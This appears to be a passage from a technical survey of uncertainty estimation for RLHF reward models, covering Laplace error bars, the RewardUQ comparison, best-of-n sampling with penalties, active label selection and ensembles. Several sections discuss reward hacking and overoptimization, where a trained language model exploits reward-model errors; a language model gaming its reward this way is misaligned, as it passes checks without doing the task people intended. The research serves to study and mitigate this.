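Even if the Gaussian matches the exact posterior perfectly, the model itself can be wrong. Only new labels can reveal such errors, and they should come from the conditions in which the reward model will be used. Held-out comparisons from the training set are the easiest test, because they share its prompts, annotators and kinds of response. *RewardUQ* used a harder test by training on UltraFeedback and testing on RewardBench, a separate benchmark. Responses that a language model produced while optimizing the reward are harder still, because optimization tends to find responses that the reward model overrates.

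The most useful pairs for checking the error bars are those where the model is confident, meaning that the mean margin is several standard deviations from zero. When the margin is very uncertain, the averaged probability is usually near one half, and single labels can't show whether the error bar was right. If the model predicts 92% agreement for a group of confident pairs and annotators agree with it only 80% of the time, a hundred independent labels are enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. An average over all pairs could easily hide this gap, because responses that exploit the reward model may be a small part of the test set.

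The data split determines which error the test can detect. Holding out all the labels from some annotators tests whether the rewards carry over to other people. Holding out every response with a certain feature, such as tables, tests the error bars in a direction that the training data doesn't measure. To check for cycles like the one among A, B and C, a developer can collect repeated labels on a few pairs and compare the observed shares with the predictions.

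We can test for errors in the embedding by adding one serious mistake to each of several responses that the model scores highly, then scoring them again. The right preference is known without asking an annotator. The reward should fall, or at least the error bar on the difference between the two scores should widen. If neither happens, the embedding doesn't represent that kind of mistake in a way the head can use. In that case, a better approximation to the posterior won't fix the error bar, and more comparisons of the same kind as before won't either.

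## Measured results in calibration, response selection and label collection

Labels from people are slow and expensive to collect, so Yang and colleagues, Das and colleagues, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* all used another model as the annotator. This makes large experiments possible, but people might not have agreed with the labels. *RewardUQ* instead tested reward models on a public benchmark and examined the error bars themselves rather than one particular use of them.

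### Four kinds of error bar on one benchmark

*RewardUQ* compares the Bayesian linear head with two ensembles and a dropout method.

| Method | Source of the error bar | Width factor β | Largest base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear head | unweighted Hessian of a single head | 0.5 | 32B |
| Ensemble of small heads | 20 two-layer networks on the same embedding | 2 | 32B |
| Ensemble of adapters | 8 adapters, each with its own linear head | not stated | 4B |
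| Dropout | 20 random masks on the embedding | 2 | 4B |

The dropout method trains the language model directly on the comparisons, using direct preference optimization (DPO). A response's reward is then proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before, apart from a constant for each prompt. The program scores each response 20 times, setting a random part of the embedding to zero each time, to get a spread of rewards.

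The researchers trained reward models on three datasets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), a Skywork dataset (77,000) and the preference data for the Tulu 3 model (273,000). They started from either generic Qwen 3 models (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) or Skywork reward models (0.6 to 8 billion), which had already been trained on about 26 million comparisons. They tested the models on RewardBench and averaged the results over its four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

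To rank the methods, the researchers combined accuracy and confidence in one score. A prediction is right if the preferred response has the higher reward, and confident if the two reward intervals don't overlap. Let W be the share of predictions that are right, CT the share that are confident and right, and CF the share that are confident and wrong. The ranking score is

CT/(W + α(1 − W)) − CF/((1 − W) + αW).

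With α = 0, this is the fraction of right predictions that are confident minus the fraction of wrong predictions that are confident, so accuracy by itself doesn't affect it. With α = 1, it is CT − CF. The researchers chose α = 0.2.

Even at 0.2, accuracy has a large effect. A model that is right 80% of the time and has no error bars, so that every prediction counts as confident, scores 0.40. If it gains error bars, and 60% of its right predictions but only 10% of its wrong ones still count as confident, its score rises to 0.52. A model that is right 90% of the time scores 0.62 without error bars. A method can therefore rank first because its rewards are better, even if its error bars are worse.

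The score also depends on β. If β is zero, every prediction counts as confident, and if β is very large, none does and the score is zero. The best value lies in between and differs between methods. The researchers don't list β among the parameters they searched, so some of the difference in scores between methods may come from the choice of β.

Before ranking, the researchers discarded settings with a calibration error above 0.05, or with probability bounds that missed the observed frequencies by more than 0.01 on average. The calibration threshold doesn't test the Gaussian, because the predicted probability depends only on the mean rewards, not their covariance. Wide bounds make the bounds threshold easy to pass, but a model without error bars can pass it too. Its upper and lower bounds both equal its predicted probability, so its average miss in one direction is half its calibration error,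 and it passes if its calibration error is 0.02 or less.

The linear head had the highest ranking score in most comparisons, but the ensemble of small heads beat it on UltraFeedback. The researchers tuned all the methods on UltraFeedback and then trained them on the other two datasets. The linear head has only two hyperparameters, a learning rate and λ, so their tuned values may simply carry over better to new data.

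The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of method. The Skywork embeddings gave higher accuracy and a larger share of predictions that were both confident and correct. However, the linear head's error bars are harder to interpret with these embeddings, because the model that produces them had already been trained on more than 400 times as many comparisons as UltraFeedback contains, and the Hessian includes only the comparisons used to fit the head.

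Larger base models brought diminishing returns. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence, since the share of confident errors fell more slowly than the share of confident correct predictions rose. Calibration errors were similar across methods and typically below 0.1. The ensemble of small heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was an exception, as its bounds failed to contain the observed frequencies much more often.

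The linear head in this comparison only resembles the Laplace approximation, because its Hessian is unweighted and it was trained for a single epoch. On all four Skywork models, the search selected 0.1, the largest learning rate on its grid, possibly because smaller rates left the head far from its posterior mode after one epoch. A head at the mode with a weighted Hessian could score better or worse than published.

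### Best-of-n sampling with a penalty

Yang and colleagues tested whether error bars help select better responses. A 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences, served as the gold standard. A 1.4-billion-parameter language model wrote two responses to each training prompt, and the gold model labeled the better one. The researchers then trained a 70-million-parameter reward model on these labels and fitted Laplace-LoRA to it.

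The test used 12,500 generated responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. The small model chose the best of n responses, and the gold model scored that choice. Some runs chose by the plain reward, and others applied the standard-deviation or variance penalty with strength k.

One set of 12,500 responses is enough to estimate the result for every smaller n. Sort the N responses to a prompt by the small model's reward, lowest first. If n of them are drawn at random, the ith response wins with probability

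C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The numerator counts the draws in which the other n − 1 responses all rank below the ith. With N = 4 and n = 2, the probabilities are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The average gold score with these weights is an unbiased estimate for best-of-n sampling.

The paper measures the strength of the selection by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original language model. If there are no ties, a response at fraction u of the way up the ranking becomes nuⁿ⁻¹ times as likely, which gives a divergence of

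log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is 1.8 for n = 16, 3.6 for n = 100 and 8.4 for n = 12,500. (An early version of the paper prints a plus sign before the second term.)

With the plain reward, the small model's score for the chosen responses kept rising with n, but the gold score started to fall at very large n. Both penalties gave considerably better gold scores in that range. They performed about equally well, though the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better, especially at smaller n. Combining Laplace-LoRA with an ensemble improved the results further. The paper presents these gains as curves, without a numerical summary.

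The experiment supports the basic idea, since the penalty grew as selection became stronger and improved the gold score. But the plain reward model failed only at values of n far above the 16 or so that a developer might use. The paper also compares several values of k without giving a rule for choosing one, and a developer without a gold model would need new human labels to tell which k works best.

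The test is also fairly mild because the same language model wrote the training responses and the candidates, so even the unusual responses that selection picked out were ones that this language model could produce. The reward model, with 70 million parameters, is also tiny by current standards. Yang and colleagues note that Gao and colleagues had found larger reward models to be less prone to this kind of failure, so the penalty might have less to correct in a larger one.

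### Choosing comparisons with the posterior

Error bars can also help decide which comparisons to label. Cercola and colleagues sample a leading response from the posterior, then score each candidate rival on its predicted strength and on the variance of its preference probability against the leader. They standardize the two scores and combine them using a weight between 0 (variance only) and 1 (strength only).

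The first test was the Rosenbrock function, a standard optimization problem whose minimum lies in a narrow, curved valley. The program is given only which of two points is better, not the function's values. The new method was compared with preferential Bayesian optimization, which models the function with a Gaussian process. In two dimensions, the new method's final error was 44% lower on average over five runs. The Gaussian process method completed only about 850 queries in the ten hours allowed. In ten dimensions, it ran out of memory after 650 queries, while the new method completed all 4,000 queries allowed.

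These results provide little evidence about Laplace error bars, because the Gaussian process also used the Laplace approximation. The new method had the advantage of a neural network whose last layer stays the same size as queries accumulate, whereas a Gaussian process becomes much slower. A set of 38 runs in two dimensions with different mixing weights is more relevant. A weight of 0.5 required the fewest queries, which suggests that the variance was useful in those runs.

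The second test used a 70-million-parameter language model and dialogues from a public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. PairRM, a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, provided the labels. The table gives the accuracy of the trained reward model on new comparisons.

| Weight on the rival's strength | 1,400 labels, mean of three runs | 3,500 labels, one run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6% | 58.7% |
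| 0.2 | 58.5% | 58.9% |
| 0.5 | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| 0.8 | 57.7% | 61.5% |
| 1 | 59.3% | 63.5% |
| Random pairs | 56.1% | 54.9% |

The paper describes its best results as improvements of 6% and 14%, which are 3.6 and 8.6 percentage points. With 1,400 labels, the best setting beat random pairs by about 2.4 standard errors (calculated from the reported spread over three runs), but the researchers picked that setting from five. The 3,500-label results come from a single run, in which random pairs gave a lower accuracy than they had with 1,400 labels. Since more data should help, run-to-run variation is probably large.

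Still, every setting beat random pairs in both experiments, which would be surprising if the method had no effect. It is less clear that the variance caused the improvement. With 3,500 labels, the best setting did not use the variance to choose the rival, so the posterior mattered mainly through the choice of the leader. Cercola and colleagues suggest that exploration becomes less useful once the reward model is accurate enough, but an accuracy of 63.5% is not much better than guessing.

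*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* compares its selection rule only with random selection in the language-model test. Its related-work section cites ten papers on active learning for preference data, and a comparison with one of their methods, or with the same rule using an ensemble's spread, would have been more informative.

### Choosing comparisons by coverage

Das and colleagues first prove that choosing prompts at random can fail. In their example, each of N prompts has two responses. The feature difference is (1, 0) for every prompt except one, where it is (−½, √3/2). The true weights are c·(½, √3/2), so the better response has a margin of c/2 on every prompt.

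Suppose that N = 10,000, c = 18.4 and the learner collects labels for 100 random prompts. The sample will probably not include the unusual prompt, and the labels on the others will almost certainly all favor the better response. Among weight vectors no longer than c, the best fit is then (c, 0). With these weights, the learner chooses the better response on ordinary prompts, but the margin on the unusual prompt is −c/2, so it chooses the wrong response there. This failure has a probability of at least 98%.

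The proof depends on judging the learner by its worst prompt, where the loss in reward is 9.2. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the loss is less than 0.001. A developer who cares mostly about typical use would hardly notice it, but concern about rare, dangerous requests is a good reason to use the worst-case measure.

Das and colleagues' algorithm selects the pair whose margin has the widest error bar for labeling. With the unweighted matrix and λ = 1, every margin in the example starts with a variance of 1. One comparison on an ordinary prompt reduces the variance to 0.5 for ordinary prompts but only to 0.875 for the unusual one, so the algorithm selects the unusual prompt next. Das and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, where T is the number of labels. Halving the bound therefore takes about four times as many labels.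 The bound also grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

In the first experiment, GPT-2 wrote continuations of film reviews and a sentiment classifier provided the preferences. With 5% of the comparisons, the algorithm produced a more accurate reward model than random selection did with 40%. The researchers then trained language models by reinforcement learning. The one whose reward model used 10% of the comparisons, chosen by the algorithm, won 60% of the time against the one whose reward model used a random 40%.

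The second experiment used gemma-2b, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, and took a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. The algorithm again won 60% of the time against random selection, with 2,000 labels each and 2,000 test prompts. Sampling error on the test prompts is about one percentage point, not including variation between training runs. The researchers built the pool of 8,000 comparisons so that careful selection would matter. More than half of the pairs had nearly equal rewards, and only 1,000 had a large difference.

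The tested program uses the unweighted matrix V, so with a fixed embedding it would have selected the same comparisons regardless of the annotator's answers. In the first experiment, 5% of the pool is about 250 comparisons, fewer than the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2's embedding, so at that point the program was mostly selecting comparisons in directions that no earlier comparison had covered. The results are good evidence for choosing varied comparisons, but they don't test the Laplace posterior.

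The program also doesn't update V between picks within a batch. If a group of near-duplicates has the widest error bars, the batch may contain many of them, although the first few provide most of the information.

### A direct test of acting on uncertainty

Outside preference learning, *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (Felicioni, Maystre and colleagues, 2024) compares programs that differ only in their use of uncertainty. Each program reads a text, chooses an action and receives the reward for that action alone. In one task, the program decides whether to publish users' comments. Publishing a toxic comment brings a large penalty, and withholding any comment brings a neutral reward.

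A greedy program always takes the action with the highest predicted reward. If it wrongly predicts that a type of comment is toxic, it never publishes comments of that type and never gets the feedback that would correct the mistake. Thompson sampling instead draws a set of weights from the posterior and takes the action with the highest predicted reward under those weights, so it sometimes publishes comments whose toxicity is uncertain, though less often as the posterior narrows.

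Felicioni and colleagues tested Thompson sampling with the Laplace approximation, dropout and epinets, which are small added networks whose random inputs vary the prediction. All three ended with less regret than the greedy program. This supports acting on uncertainty, but doesn't show that the Laplace approximation is better than the other two methods. The rewards were also numbers with assumed Gaussian noise, so the curvature didn't depend on the margin, whereas it does for comparisons.

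### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a harder test than best-of-n sampling because it changes the language model, which can then produce responses it would almost never have written before. In the conclusion of the latest version of their paper, Yang and colleagues report that Laplace-LoRA also achieved the highest gold reward in reinforcement learning without a Kullback–Leibler penalty. (An early version covers only best-of-n sampling.) Developers normally use this penalty, which already limits how much the language model can change, so the error bars may help less in practice.

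*RewardUQ* leaves out reinforcement learning to separate the quality of the error bars from the effects of the training algorithm. Cercola and colleagues list using their error bars in policy optimization as future work.

There is also theory on how training should use an uncertain reward. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a whole distribution for each reward. If b is the strength of the Kullback–Leibler penalty, their pessimistic rule replaces the uncertain reward r with

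−b log E[exp(−r/b)].

For a Gaussian reward with mean m and variance s², this equals m − s²/(2b). It is the variance penalty Yang and colleagues used, with k = 1/(2b). The penalty on uncertainty should therefore be stronger when the Kullback–Leibler penalty is weaker, which makes sense because training can then move further from familiar responses. In the running example, the feature's reward of 0.897 with variance 0.327 becomes 0.73 for b = 1 and −0.74 for b = 0.1.

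The same formula covers several rules for combining an ensemble's scores. It approaches the average of the members' scores as b grows and the lowest score as b shrinks. Keeping only the first two terms of its expansion gives the mean minus a multiple of the variance. For an ensemble, the result cannot fall below the lowest member's score, but for a Gaussian it has no lower limit.

This makes the shape of the lower tail important, and the Gaussian can get that tail badly wrong. With ten wins in ten, λ = 0.01 and b = 1, the Gaussian gives an adjusted reward of 5.25 − 8.04 = −2.8, so training would discourage a feature that annotators preferred every time. The exact posterior gives about 4.5. A developer with separable comparisons should compute the average from posterior samples instead of using the variance formula.

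*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) uses a Bayesian reward model in reinforcement learning, but without the Laplace approximation. The model reads a few example comparisons along with the prompt, so users can steer it without retraining. For each pair of responses, it outputs a Beta distribution over the preference probability. Training on mathematics problems with this model as the reward gave better results than training with an ordinary reward model, and beat training with a program that checks the answers by more than 2.5 percentage points.

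The width of the Beta distribution has a different meaning from a Laplace error bar. Hong and colleagues show that their loss for a single comparison has a unique minimum, which depends on the prior, a penalty setting and the number of examples in the prompt. With a uniform prior, ten examples and a penalty setting of 1, the loss is lowest at an average preference probability of 11/12, or 92%, the same as the estimate after ten wins in ten comparisons. This target is the same whether the training set contains thousands of similar responses or none. The network may still learn to be less confident about unusual responses, but the loss doesn't tie its confidence to the amount of similar training data.

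### Ensembles and the errors they share

Ensembles are the usual alternative to the Laplace approximation, but their members can make the same mistake. In the earlier work that Yang and colleagues summarize, Coste and colleagues found that ensembles reduce overoptimization, whether one uses the members' average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for spread. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), by Eisenstein and colleagues, found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, since optimization can exploit all the members at once.

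Suppose that each ensemble member's error is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, each with variance 1. The average of five members then has an error variance of 1.2, of which the shared part accounts for 1. If someone picks the best of 1,000 equally good responses, a single member overstates the winner's quality by about 4.6, and the average of five overstates it by about 3.5. Adding more members can't reduce this below 3.2. The spread between members doesn't measure the shared part, so a penalty based on the spread can't remove it.

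The Laplace approximation starts from one trained model, so it doesn't average away even the errors specific to that model. But it can show uncertainty where every member of an ensemble would give the same score. For example, several linear heads trained on the same comparisons with an ordinary ℓ2 penalty are identical if each reaches its minimum, because there is only one mode. Their spread is zero even for tables, which no annotator has judged, whereas the Laplace error bar keeps its prior width.

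To make such an ensemble useful, its members have to differ. One way is to draw a random starting point for each head from the prior and penalize its distance from that point instead of from zero. In a direction where the data's curvature is s, the resulting variance is approximately λ/(s + λ)². Another way is to resample the comparisons for each head. If the model is correct, this gives a variance of about s/(s + λ)². Doing both gives the sum,

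λ/(s + λ)² + s/(s + λ)² = 1/(s + λ),

which is the Laplace variance. In the running example, the two parts are 0.107 and 0.220, and they add up to 0.327. For a linear head, a well-designed ensemble is therefore a slower way to get the same error bar.

*RewardUQ* trains its small heads from random starting points with a penalty for moving away from them, but without resampling. In the linear case, this would make the error bars about right in unmeasured directions and too narrow in well-measured ones. The running example's standard deviation would be 0.33 instead of 0.57. Small nonlinear networks can behave differently because they can also converge to different modes.

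Both methods keep the embedding frozen, so neither captures uncertainty about it. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, Zhang and colleagues found that ensembles of last layers brought only limited improvement in best-of-n sampling, while ensembles of adapters did about as well as ensembles of full models. A Laplace approximation on the head probably has the same limits. The linear head's strong results in *RewardUQ* are consistent with this, because the embeddings it used had already been trained on millions of comparisons.

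Adapters let both ensembles and the Laplace approximation represent uncertainty in more of the model's weights. Yang and colleagues' combination of the two is reasonable because different members can find different modes, and the Gaussian around each mode adds uncertainty about directions that the data don't cover. The combination doesn't remove errors that all the members learn from the same labels. Liu and colleagues accordingly treat reward hacking as a problem of making decisions with a misspecified model, which is separate from how precisely the data determine the model's weights.
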